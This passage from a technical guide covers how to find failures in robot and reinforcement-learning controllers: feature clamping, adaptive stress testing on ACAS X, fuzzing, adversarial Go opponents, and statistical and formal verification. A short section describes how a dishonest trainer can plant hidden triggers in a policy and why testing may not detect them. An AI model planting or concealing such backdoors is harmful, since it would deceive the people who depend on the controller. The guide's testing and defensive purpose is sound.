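**Testing the features by intervention.** All these detection scores predict failure, but none shows that a feature caused it. The same is true of *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), which looks for sparse features associated with success or failure in 500 rollouts.

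Ahmed and colleagues intervened on features for movement decisions in simulation. With OpenVLA, clamping one feature made the arm move in the named direction for 12 of 14 movements. The share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Clamping other features or random directions raised it by no more than 8 percentage points, so a general disturbance is unlikely to explain the effect. But the feature was clamped at 1.5 times the highest value it had reached during fitting, so the test doesn't show how much it matters at normal strength.

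With π0.5, the features' names were misleading about the effects of clamping them. One feature was active when the arm was about to move in the +x direction, but clamping it reduced the share of steps with that movement from 36% to 6%. With random features, the share was 48%. The feature reliably indicated the coming movement and also influenced it, but an examiner who relied on its name would have predicted an increase. Directions from ordinary probes had the same problem.

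A large effect may also be weak evidence of what a particular feature does. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), researchers set selected features to zero while robot policies ran. In one part of π0.5, success fell sharply whatever the features' rank. The researchers interpret this as broad sensitivity, not as evidence that the features control specific events.

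**Explaining failures.** Ahmed and colleagues also had a language model describe each failure from the features that had been active. It named the right type of failure for 15 of 48 failed OpenVLA episodes, about as often as a mechanical rule did. Its descriptions often rely on a feature being inactive, for example when no "bowl grasped" feature turns on. But a feature can be given a label even if it is inactive 95% of the time that the label applies, so its inactivity is weak evidence that the policy did not detect the grasp. The clamping tests covered movements, not states such as a grasped bowl, and the team did not test whether turning on a missing feature would prevent the failure.

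The list of concepts also limits the search for shortcuts. The monitor uses only named features, so it leaves out a feature for a roadside marker unless someone thought to list markers.

A sparse autoencoder can also lose information that the policy needs. On new starting states for the Spatial tasks, OpenVLA's autoencoder left 22% of the variation in the activations unexplained. For the part of π0.5 that moves the real robot, the unexplained share was 43% on the stove task and 31% on the cups task. To check whether this loss matters, an examiner can run the policy on the reconstructed activations and see whether its return falls. In the Heist agent, reconstructions preserved at least 99.6% of performance. Ablations should start from the reconstruction, so that reconstruction errors are not mistaken for effects of the ablation.

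### Choosing which features to ablate

The autoencoder for OpenVLA has 16,384 features, too many to ablate one at a time in full rollouts. SHAP could rank them, but a test on a language model suggests that its rankings are not very reliable. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained probes to judge from sparse features in GPT-2 Small whether a film review was positive. They used SHAP to score 116 features, then steered each one and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

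The correlation between a feature's SHAP score and the size of its effect was 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. SHAP did not significantly predict the direction of the effect for either. For the neural network, SHAP and two gradient-based methods correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they have found the features that matter.

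Part of the disagreement may come from the design. SHAP explained the probe, while the experiment measured the language model, which may not use everything a probe can detect. Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested only one model, layer and task, and a controller could give different results. As with inputs, an examiner should use the scores only to decide what to test first.

### When internal access is worth the cost

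For finding out whether the delivery vehicle depends on the marker, the crossed test is more direct and takes less work than any method in this toolkit. Internal access is more useful once that test has found a problem and an engineer has to choose a repair. It also helps when the suspect feature is in the policy's memory, where editing the current observation cannot change it.

For the delivery vehicle, the examiner could first probe the activations recorded during the 800 crossed runs. If the probe detects the unmarked obstacles that the vehicle fails to brake for, that layer contains the information, and the fault probably lies in how the policy uses it. Patching can then locate the channels through which the marker affects braking. If the probe fails, the network may not be detecting those obstacles, but the examiner should try other layers and a more flexible probe before concluding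 this.

A sparse autoencoder is harder to justify. Ahmed and colleagues fitted each of their OpenVLA autoencoders to three or four million activation vectors, and they needed a simulator to label every frame with the concepts. An autoencoder may also become outdated if the controller is trained further, since the roles of individual channels in the Heist agent drifted as training continued. It makes most sense for a large controller that will stay in service unchanged for a long time and whose failures are too harmful to investigate by trial and error.

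## Searching for failures that nobody suspected

Crossed tests and probes start from features that someone already suspects, so they miss failures that involve none of those features. They can also miss failures that occur only when conditions combine. The depot vehicle may brake well on a slope, on a wet floor and in a tight turn, yet skid when all three occur together. An examiner cannot simply test every combination, because 20 conditions that can each be present or absent give more than a million combinations.

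Random testing doesn't require testers to guess a failure in advance, but it rarely finds uncommon ones. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained agents to keep a simulated humanoid standing, and a typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 10,000 episodes would have only a 9% chance of including a fall. Even a test of 300,000 episodes, more than the team used for training, would have about a 7% chance of including none.

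A *failure search* uses the results of earlier runs to choose which conditions to try next. It can vary the starting state and the *disturbances*, meaning anything outside the controller that affects the run, such as wind, sensor noise or other people's movements. The search scores each run by how close it came to failure. For the depot vehicle, the score could be the smallest distance to any obstacle, and the search would look for conditions that reduce it to zero.

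If the disturbances are unlimited, the search will nearly always find a failure, but the result may be worthless. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment and cause a crash that no controller could prevent. The search therefore has to account for how likely the disturbances are.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the simulator as a decision problem for a second agent, the adversary. At each time step t, the adversary chooses a disturbance xₜ, the simulator moves to its next state, and the controller responds as usual. If sₜ is the state of the simulator, the adversary tries to maximize

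p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T),

on condition that the run ends in a failure. Here p comes from a model of how often each disturbance occurs in reality.

The adversary can learn to do this by reinforcement learning, with the following reward:

- At every step before the end, it receives log p(xₜ | sₜ).
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a bonus R.
- If the run ends without one, it receives −d, where d is the *miss distance*, a measure of how far the run was from failing.

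Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most likely one has the highest total. The miss distance guides the adversary before it finds any failure, because near misses score higher than wide ones.

Suppose that the depot vehicle's obstacle sensor drops out in 1% of time steps, independently each time, and that the adversary decides when. Over ten steps, with R = 100 and d in metres, three runs would score as follows:

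| Run | Sum of log probabilities | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five dropouts, collision | −23.1 | 100 | 76.9 |
| Two dropouts at a bend, collision | −9.3 | 100 | 90.7 |
| No dropouts, passes 1.5 m from the obstacle | −0.1 | −1.5 | −1.6 |

The second run has the highest total, and it is nearly a million times as likely as the first. The bonus R has to be large, because with R = 0 the uneventful third run would have the highest total.

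### How the adversary searches

Many simulators don't let a tester read their internal state or choose a disturbance directly. Lee and colleagues need only control of the random seed at each step. The seed determines which disturbance the simulator draws, so a list of seeds determines the whole run. Their algorithm is a version of *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible runs. Each branch is a seed, and each point in the tree is the list of seeds that leads to it. One pass works like this:

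1. Start at the root and follow existing branches. At each point, take the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n), where Q is the average total reward that has followed that seed, N is the number of visits to the point, n is the number of times the search has tried the seed, and c is a constant. The second term favours seeds that the search has rarely tried.
2. Add a new random seed at a point whenever it has fewer than kN^α seeds. Lee and colleagues used k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, which allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits. Without a limit, the search would keep trying new seeds and learn little about any of them.
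3. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds.
4. Update Q along the path, and save the run if its total reward is the highest so far.

Replaying the saved seeds reproduces the failure exactly, provided that the simulator is deterministic once its seed is fixed.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) acknowledge in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the method needs accurate models of everyone and everything in the scene, and that it may settle on a failure that is only the most likely of those nearby. They also argue that the most likely failure provides a bound, since all other failures are at most as likely. This is true only if the search has found the most likely failure overall, and even then it limits only the probability of each single sequence. Many unlikely sequences can add up to a considerable risk, so estimating the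 overall failure probability requires other methods.

### Failures in one system but not another

Lee and colleagues also describe a *differential* version, which looks for conditions in which one system fails and a baseline system does not. It runs two copies of the simulator with the same seeds, one for each system. The adversary's total reward is

(R or −d₁) − (R or −d₂) + the log probabilities from both copies,

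where each bracket takes the value R if that system fails and minus its miss distance if it does not. The adversary therefore gains by driving the first system towards failure while keeping the second away from it.

After retraining a controller, an engineer can use differential search to look for new faults, with the previous version as the baseline. The baseline's success also shows that the task was possible, as the comparison policies do in ReCCoVER. But differential search does not direct the adversary toward failures that both versions share, so it cannot replace a search on the new controller alone.

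### Near mid-air collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues applied both versions to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. They defined a failure as a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

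In the first test, both aircraft in each encounter had ACAS X. The adversary controlled what the pilots did when they had no instruction to follow, using a model of pilot behaviour built from US radar data. The simulated pilots obeyed the first ACAS X instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The search ran 2,000 simulations from each of 100 starting situations and found a near collision from 18 of those situations. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none.

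The near collisions usually had several causes, and some patterns recurred:

- The aircraft crossed in altitude after the instruction but before the pilots responded, so that one began its climb from underneath the other.
- One aircraft turned unusually fast while the other descended steeply.
- A pilot first did the opposite of what ACAS X had instructed.
- An aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass.

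With three aircraft, the search found near collisions from 25 of 100 starting situations. In some of these, the aircraft exchanged conflicting messages about which should climb and which should descend. All three then received the same instruction and closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew this could happen and were working on it. This failure is arguably the most useful finding, because it comes from how the systems coordinate and does not require anyone to fly recklessly.

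The differential search started from 2,700 situations and kept the ten best runs from each. It found 28 near collisions that occurred with a later prototype of ACAS X but not with TCAS. The reverse search found 39 that occurred with TCAS but not with ACAS X. Several of these runs came from the same starting situation, so it is fairer to compare the number of situations, which was 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. In some encounters, ACAS X did worse because it warns pilots later, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending quickly.

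None of these figures is a failure rate, because the team chose starting situations that were likely to lead to a near collision and the adversary then chose the manoeuvres. The search could not find failures caused by noisy sensors or by pilots who ignored instructions altogether, because the simulation contained neither.

ACAS X uses decision rules that its developers computed in advance with a probabilistic model, not a deep-learning policy, so its particular failures are not evidence of what a neural network would do. The search method can still be applied to neural networks because it does not use the internals of the system under test. Koren and colleagues set out the same problem for a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The adversary pushes the cart at every step, and a failure occurs when the pole tips or the cart moves too far. They give no results for this example,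 so it shows how to apply the method but not how well it works.

### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Adaptive stress testing works best when a miss distance can guide it. When the only signal is success or failure, and failures are very rare, a search has almost nothing to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore learn from earlier versions of the policy, which fail more often. They record the starting conditions and outcomes of training episodes, then train a second network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To test the final policy, they draw many starting conditions at random, run the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat until it fails.

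They tried this in two simulators. In TORCS, a car had to drive along a randomly generated track without hitting a wall, and the starting condition was the shape of the track. In the humanoid task, it was the body's initial posture. The table gives medians over five agents:

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure by random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes with the failure predictor | 5 | 33 |
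| Saving in episodes | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Saving in time, including training the predictor | 27-fold | 61-fold |

The time savings are smaller because the predictor took 5 minutes to train for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. On real equipment, where each episode is slow and may need a supervisor, the saving in episodes matters more.

The team also tried repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. For the humanoid, this found a failure after a median of 10,000 episodes, a large improvement for very little work. But one of the five agents had learned to handle all those conditions while still failing in others, so replaying them found nothing and the team had to return to random testing.

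The predictor relies on the assumption that weaker versions fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a failure probability of the form

f(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ),

where x is the starting condition and θ identifies the version of the policy. If an early version falls 1,000 times as often as the final one from every posture, h differs by a factor of 1,000 but g stays the same. The ranking of postures by risk is then identical, and the predictor can learn it from the version that provides more examples.

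Policy confounding breaks this assumption. The maze agent stopped using the start signal as it trained, so an early version would have succeeded from some states where the final version fails. A predictor trained mainly on early versions could rate those states as safe. The examiner should therefore use some of the test budget for conditions that the predictor rates as safe, especially states away from the policy's usual path.

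Later methods use predictors in other ways. *STARLA*, which *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reviews, predicts failure from the agent's own estimates of the return and uses the prediction to guide its search. This requires more access to the agent than watching its actions does.

### Fuzzing

*Fuzzing* is a software-testing method that runs a program on large numbers of slightly altered inputs. For a policy, the input is usually a starting state or a description of the scene. MDPFuzz, which Qi Pang and colleagues introduced in 2022, works as follows:

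1. Run the policy from random starting states, and measure how much the return changes when each state changes slightly. Put the states in a pool.
2. Pick a state from the pool, favouring those with the largest changes in return, alter it a little and run the policy again.
3. If the policy fails, record the failure. Otherwise, add the altered state to the pool if it lowered the return or led to an unfamiliar sequence of states.
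4. Repeat from step 2.

The test for unfamiliar sequences is a form of *coverage guidance*, which is meant to widen the search. Pang and colleagues reported that it found more failures. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* and found serious errors in the original program. In one task, it stored the state at the end of each run instead of the start, so later tests began after the agents had finished or failed. The original result held in that task with the errors in place, but after the team corrected them, a simpler fuzzer without coverage guidance did better there and in two of the other three original tasks.

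They then reimplemented the method and compared it with random testing on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests each. Both fuzzers beat random testing on six. The simple fuzzer always found at least as many failures as the full one, and in most tasks it took less than half the time. On the seventh task, a simulated lunar lander, all three methods performed equally. This was the hardest task, because the lander failed from only about 0.5% of starting states. The result is discouraging because fuzzing is most needed when failures are rare.

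Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared five fuzzers with random testing, including a version of MDPFuzz updated after the replication. Each method ran for 12 hours, five times per task. BipedalWalker is a simulated two-legged robot on rough ground, and the CARLA task is driving in traffic. To estimate the number of kinds of crash, the team grouped crashes with similar paths:

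| Method | BipedalWalker crashes | Kinds | CARLA crashes | Kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 8,026 | 15.8 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz, updated | 11,945 | 13.0 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz, which rewards varied behaviour | 7,330 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model, which generates scenes with a neural network | 1,050 | 2.0 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz, which seeks novel situations | 1,000 | 2.0 | 140 | 7.4 |
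| SeqDivFuzz, which stops repetitive runs early | 97 | 2.0 | 77 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but in CARLA they were of only two kinds. In the crash totals, Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the start or the path differs, so thousands of them could have the same cause.

Random testing did better than four of the five fuzzers on BipedalWalker, largely because it spent no time choosing tests. Failures were also easier to find than they would be with a mature controller, since the walker failed in 1.6% of random tests and the CARLA driver in 7.2%. In CARLA, 15.2% of MDPFuzz's tests were crashes, compared with 6.6% for random testing. This gain is useful but far smaller than the savings Uesato and colleagues achieved on much rarer failures.

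Kang and colleagues single out SeqDivFuzz for finding diverse crash behaviour. Their results do not support this for BipedalWalker, where SeqDivFuzz found two kinds of behaviour and random testing found nearly 16. They give its BipedalWalker score as 8 in the text, but in their results table that figure measures the variety of starting conditions.

The five fuzzers and random testing rarely found crashes from the same starting conditions, so using several methods is sensible. An examiner with a fixed budget could divide it between random tests, a fast fuzzer and a fuzzer that rewards variety, then compare the kinds of failure each finds.

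### Using a cheap system to search an expensive one

Fuzzers can need hundreds of thousands of runs, which is impossible on a real robot and slow in a detailed simulator. A simpler simulator is faster, but the failures it finds may not happen on the real robot. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) use many runs in the simpler simulator to choose a small number to do in the detailed simulator or on the robot, and correct the simpler simulator's results as they go.

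They first train a model on the expensive results so far, to predict how badly the real system would do in a new scenario. To estimate the risk of a particular scenario, they sample similar ones and calculate

predicted risk + β × (average cheap result on extra scenarios − average cheap result on the scenarios used for the prediction).

The coefficient β depends on how closely the quick results follow the model's predictions. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.50, the two averages of the quick results are 0.60 and 0.40, and β is 0.5. The averages differ by 0.20, so the corrected estimate is 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.60. If the quick results are unrelated to the predictions, β is near zero and they barely change the estimate.

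The method also favours scenarios unlike those already tested, then spreads each batch across different groups of likely failures. With these two steps, it finds fewer but more varied failures. In an experiment on vehicle detection in road images, the full method found failures in 24% of its tests. Without the two steps, it found them in 32%, but a measure of how widely the failures were spread fell from 0.78 to 0.48.

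Only one of the four experiments clearly concerns a reinforcement-learning policy. In it, a four-legged robot had to follow velocity commands, and each method could run 30 resource-intensive tests. The new method found failures in about 60% of tests, compared with 50% for an earlier method called BAMS. It found the most severe failures in 20% of tests, while BAMS found none. These results come from only two repetitions, so the advantage is uncertain.

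The correction also depends on a reasonably good low-fidelity system. In a driving experiment, the correlation between low-fidelity results and predictions was only about 0.15 in the regions where failures occurred, and the low-fidelity runs added little. If a simplified simulator leaves out the camera, correction can't make it reveal failures caused by glare.

### Trained opponents

When other agents share the environment, an examiner can train one of them to make the policy fail. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues did this in simulated contests between humanoid robots, using reinforcement learning to train opponents against a fixed policy. The opponents often won without competing in any normal sense, for example by collapsing into an odd posture that made the other robot stumble. When the researchers hid the opponent's position from the original policy, it did much better against these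 opponents. This suggests that the policy had been reacting badly to what it observed, rather than simply being outplayed.

The best-known example is an attack on KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Although the adversary did not play Go well, it won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring while KataGo failed to recognize the danger. Human experts could learn the trick and use it without a computer's help.

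*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by Tom Tseng and colleagues, tested three defences against the trick: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeatedly training against new adversaries, and using a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none stopped a newly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring. A repaired controller that withstands the old attack may therefore still have the same weakness, so the examiner needs to train a new adversary against it.

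These opponents made only legal moves, so corrupted inputs cannot explain the losses. But an adversary that has practised against one fixed policy for millions of moves is much more dangerous than an ordinary passer-by. For the depot vehicle, an examiner should limit a pedestrian trained as an adversary to plausible speeds and movements, or penalize unlikely ones as adaptive stress testing does. The unrestricted adversary is more relevant if someone might deliberately interfere with the vehicle.

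### Deliberately planted triggers

Someone with access to training can plant a *trigger*, a pattern that makes the policy misbehave when it appears and has no effect otherwise. In *TrojDRL*, Panagiota Kiourti and colleagues showed that altering as little as 0.025% of the training data could be enough to plant one in a deep reinforcement-learning policy. Such a policy can pass every ordinary test because those tests do not contain the pattern.

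Failure search is poorly suited to finding triggers. Half of a trigger may have no effect, so the miss distance may not shrink as the search gets closer to the full trigger. If a trigger needs 20 yes-or-no features to have the right values, a random scene has about a one-in-a-million chance of setting it off. A predictor trained on earlier versions of the controller won't help either if someone added the trigger late in training.

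Detection works better when the examiner can make assumptions about the trigger. With access to the weights, an examiner can search for one small pattern that causes the same wrong action in many scenes. This search can find a simple patch in an image, but it may fail if the trigger is spread over several time steps or causes varied actions. Inspecting the training data can also reveal altered examples, if the examiner has all of it.

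No method is guaranteed to find every trigger. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a trigger in a classifier that no practical amount of input-output testing will detect. Their proof concerns classifiers, but there is little reason to expect policies to be easier to check. An organization that cannot trust whoever trained its controller should retrain it from data and code that it has checked, rather than rely on a search that found no triggers.

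### Choosing a search method

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Realism of the failures | Variety of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | Control of random seeds, and the probability of each disturbance | Thousands of runs per starting situation | As good as the model of disturbances | Low for each start, so use many starts |
| Failure predictor | Records from training, and choice of starting conditions | Training a predictor, then few runs | High if the starting conditions come from normal use | Limited by the failures of earlier versions |
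| Fuzzing | Choice of starting conditions, and the result of each run | Up to hundreds of thousands of runs | Needs a check that the task is possible | Differs greatly between fuzzers |
| Paired systems | A cheap system and an expensive one | Few expensive runs, many cheap ones | High, because the expensive system confirms each failure | High, because the method rewards it |
| Trained opponent | Many runs against the fixed policy | Training a second policy | Legal but possibly implausible behaviour | Often variations on one strategy |

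If training records are available, the failure predictor is a good first choice because it needs few runs. Adaptive stress testing is better for failures that develop over many steps, such as a series of badly timed movements by a pedestrian. Random tests are worth including with any method because they take little work to set up and don't depend on the search's assumptions. The conditions from the hazard analysis also make good starting points.

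### Failures that may not matter

A search may report a failure that no real controller could avoid, or one that could never occur. In one of the ACAS X encounters, the aircraft began in positions they might not have been able to reach in normal flight. Fuzzers can produce similar problems when they change one number in a scene but not the others that depend on it, for example by placing a moving car inside a wall.

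Kang and colleagues rerun each failure with a second, independently trained controller in the same conditions, and count the failure only if the second controller succeeds. This excludes impossible tasks, but it also excludes faults that both controllers share. An examiner should set aside the cases where both controllers fail for inspection, because two controllers trained in the same simulator may well have learned the same shortcut.

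Some failures disappear on a second attempt because the search has selected an unlucky run. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Where World Models Break*. They searched for conditions in which *world models*, networks that predict what will happen next, make large errors. After the search, they retested the worst conditions with new random seeds, then tested neighbouring conditions that differed by one small change. In one task, the average error near the worst conditions was 1.252, compared with at most 0.608 near the controls. The same check on a policy would show whether it fails across a range of similar conditions or only in one.

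A repeatable failure can still be too unlikely to justify a change. The developers of ACAS X could have made it warn pilots earlier to prevent collisions after sudden manoeuvres, but this would have caused more unnecessary alerts in ordinary flights. Lee and colleagues judged such sudden manoeuvres extremely rare, and rarer in reality than in their simulation, which left out the early traffic warnings that pilots receive.

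The likelihoods from the search can help decide which failures to investigate first. Two encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not had probability densities of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ and 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, so the second deserves attention first. A density depends on the units and the number of time steps, so it is not the chance of a collision per flight. It is also only as good as the model of disturbances. If the depot vehicle's sensor dropouts often come in bursts, a model that treats them as independent will assign a probability near zero to five in a row, even though they may happen every week.

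## What clean tests and formal proofs allow one to claim

A failure search that finds nothing may still have missed failures. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls such a search *falsification* and classes it among methods that give weaker guarantees than a proof. To put an upper bound on how often a policy could still fail, an examiner needs either random rollouts, which give a statistical bound, or a mathematical proof that covers a whole region of inputs.

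### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose the depot vehicle completes n random rollouts without a collision. If its true probability of failure is p per rollout and the rollouts are independent, the probability of a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

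| Clean rollouts | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 34 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 334 |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2,995,731 | 1 in a million |

At ten seconds per simulated rollout, one computer would need about three and a half days for the third row and nearly a year for the fourth. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high, because a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day would then average one collision every ten days.

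The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such tests would be clean. The 95% is not the probability that a particular controller's true rate is below the limit, which also depends on how good such controllers usually are.

The examiner should choose n in advance and count every run. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. Retraining the policy resets the count to zero. The runs also need to be independent. If all 30,000 rollouts use the same ten depot layouts, they provide little evidence about how the policy will behave in an eleventh.

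### When the simulator never separates the cue from the hazard

The limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. In the depot simulator, every obstacle has a marker in front of it. Let q be the share of real obstacles without a marker, f₁ the failure rate at marked obstacles and f₀ the failure rate at unmarked ones. The failure rate in service is

(1 − q)f₁ + q f₀.

The simulator's rollouts measure only f₁. After 30,000 clean ones with an obstacle in each, f₁ is at most 1 in 10,000, but f₀ could be anything up to 1. If 1% of real obstacles lack a marker, the upper limit in service is

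0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0101,

or about 1 in 99. Three million clean rollouts would lower this only from 1.01% to 1.00%. As with the two maze policies, no number of further runs would show which cue the policy relies on.

A crossed test that adds 300 clean rollouts with unmarked obstacles would put an upper limit of 1% on f₀ and about 1 in 5,000 on the rate in service. Confidence in the combined limit is at least 90%, since each of its two parts has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. For this question, those 300 rollouts are more useful than millions of ordinary ones, but the examiner has to suspect that the marker matters before running them.

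### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* estimates a small failure rate by making dangerous conditions more common in the test and then correcting for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of condition x in service and q(x) its probability in the test, called the *proposal*. The estimate from n rollouts is

(1/n) Σ fᵢ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where fᵢ is 1 if rollout i fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose oil on the floor affects 1 in 1,000 of the vehicle's trips. The vehicle crashes on 20% of those trips and never on a clean floor, so its true failure rate is 1 in 5,000. An ordinary test of 1,000 rollouts has an 82% chance of finding no crash at all. If the examiner instead puts oil in half of the rollouts, about 100 of the 1,000 will crash. Each crash gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

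100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002,

which is the correct rate. The standard error is about a tenth of the estimate. Ordinary testing would need more than 500,000 rollouts to be as precise.

This saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose low sun also blinds the camera on 1 in 500 trips, and the vehicle always crashes when this happens. If the proposal distribution doesn't include glare, the examiner still estimates a rate of 1 in 5,000 with the same small standard error. The true rate is 11 times higher, but the results would not reveal the mistake.

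Including a tiny amount of glare can be almost as bad as including none. If glare appears in 1 test rollout in 100,000, a test of 1,000 rollouts has a 99% chance of containing none. If one glare rollout does occur, its weight is 0.002/0.00001 = 200, so a crash in that rollout raises the estimated failure rate by 20 percentage points. A common precaution is to draw half of the rollouts from the operating distribution, which keeps every weight at or below 2. The test can still miss a rare failure, but if the half drawn from the operating distribution contains no failures, the examiner can also apply the zero-failure limit to it.

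Importance sampling can turn the results of a failure search into an estimated failure rate if the examiner knows how often each condition occurs in service. It cannot correct for conditions that the simulator cannot produce.

### Ratings for black-box policies

Organizations often buy controllers without access to their weights or training data. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes an acceptance test for such controllers. A rollout counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget, so a policy can't pass by staying safe and doing nothing. The test runs 10,000 rollouts at each of several levels of noise in the observations and actions.

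For each level, the team calculates the *Clopper–Pearson* limit, the highest failure rate still plausible given the number of failures observed. With no failures, this is the limit derived above. They require 90% confidence across all nine combinations of noise levels together, which means about 98.9% in each. They accept a policy only if its limit is at most 5%.

Of 12 policies trained with four algorithms for three simulated robots, only 2 passed when tested without noise. One policy for a four-legged robot failed its task in 1.46% of rollouts but broke the safety limit in 99.78%. A policy for a car failed in 4.60% of rollouts, which is below the threshold, but the upper limit on its failure rate was 5.10%, so the test rejected it. Without the correction for testing nine combinations, that upper limit would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed.

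Noise in the observations was especially damaging. One of the two accepted policies failed in 2.87% of rollouts without noise, 2.96% with 10% noise in its actions, and 68% with 10% noise in both its actions and observations.

The guarantee covers independent rollouts in the simulator at the noise levels tested. GS and colleagues describe the accepted levels as a certified region, but the guarantee doesn't cover levels between the ones they tested. The noisy tests also still have a marker in front of every obstacle, so a policy that relies on the marker could pass. The 5% threshold is very lenient for dangerous equipment, since 45 failure-free rollouts at a single noise level would meet it with 90% confidence.

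The same test also gives a valid lower limit on the average reward, but the limit is too low to be useful here. The accepted policy just described earned about 21.7 on average with slight action noise, while the limit was −278. The limit is so low because the formula assumes only that the return lies within a fixed range, and the published figures imply a range of 20,000.

*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) rates how well a policy follows rules about its behaviour over time. It expresses each rule in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for requirements such as "always stay at least 0.5 m from an obstacle". Each run gets a *robustness* score, which is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if the run breaks it. For the obstacle rule, the score is the smallest distance to an obstacle during the run minus 0.5 m.

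The researchers tested a racing-game policy in 100 rollouts and also applied the method to a mobile robot. For each rule, they reported the total score, the worst score and the average score of the runs that broke it. After they changed the reward and retrained the policies, the share of runs satisfying the six rules rose by an average of 43.8%, but the worst violation became less severe for only three of the rules.

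These scores are useful for finding what to improve, but they have no confidence limits. The total can hide a serious failure, since 99 runs with a margin of 1 m and one collision add up to 98.5. The worst score reflects only the runs performed, and after 100 runs without a failure, a failure rate of up to 3% is still plausible. Sakano and colleagues state that their method does not address coverage or rare events.

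### Proving a property of one decision

*Formal verification* of a neural network can cover infinitely many inputs without running the network on each. The examiner gives a program called a *solver* the network, an *input region* (usually a range for each input variable), and a *property* that the output should have throughout that region. The solver then searches for a *counterexample*, an input in the region for which the property is false.

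If the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the property holds throughout the region. If it finds one, the examiner can run the network on that input to confirm that it violates the property. If it runs out of time, we still don't know whether the property holds.

Here is how a proof can work. Suppose x is the depot vehicle's sideways offset from its lane, between −1 and 1 m, and a tiny network calculates how hard to steer back:

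y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

As before, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. A solver could start by bounding each term separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The solver could then split the region at x = 0. The second term is zero on the right and the first is zero on the left, so y is at most 1 in both halves and the property holds for the whole region.

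This method is called *branch and bound*. The solver computes a guaranteed upper bound and splits the problem further wherever that bound is too loose. Each ReLU that can be either active or inactive may double the number of cases, so a large network can have far too many to check.

### From ACAS Xu to larger networks

The standard historical example is ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce its decision tables. Each network has five inputs, which describe the two aircraft, and 300 neurons in six layers. Each of its five outputs gives a value for one possible turn advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest value.

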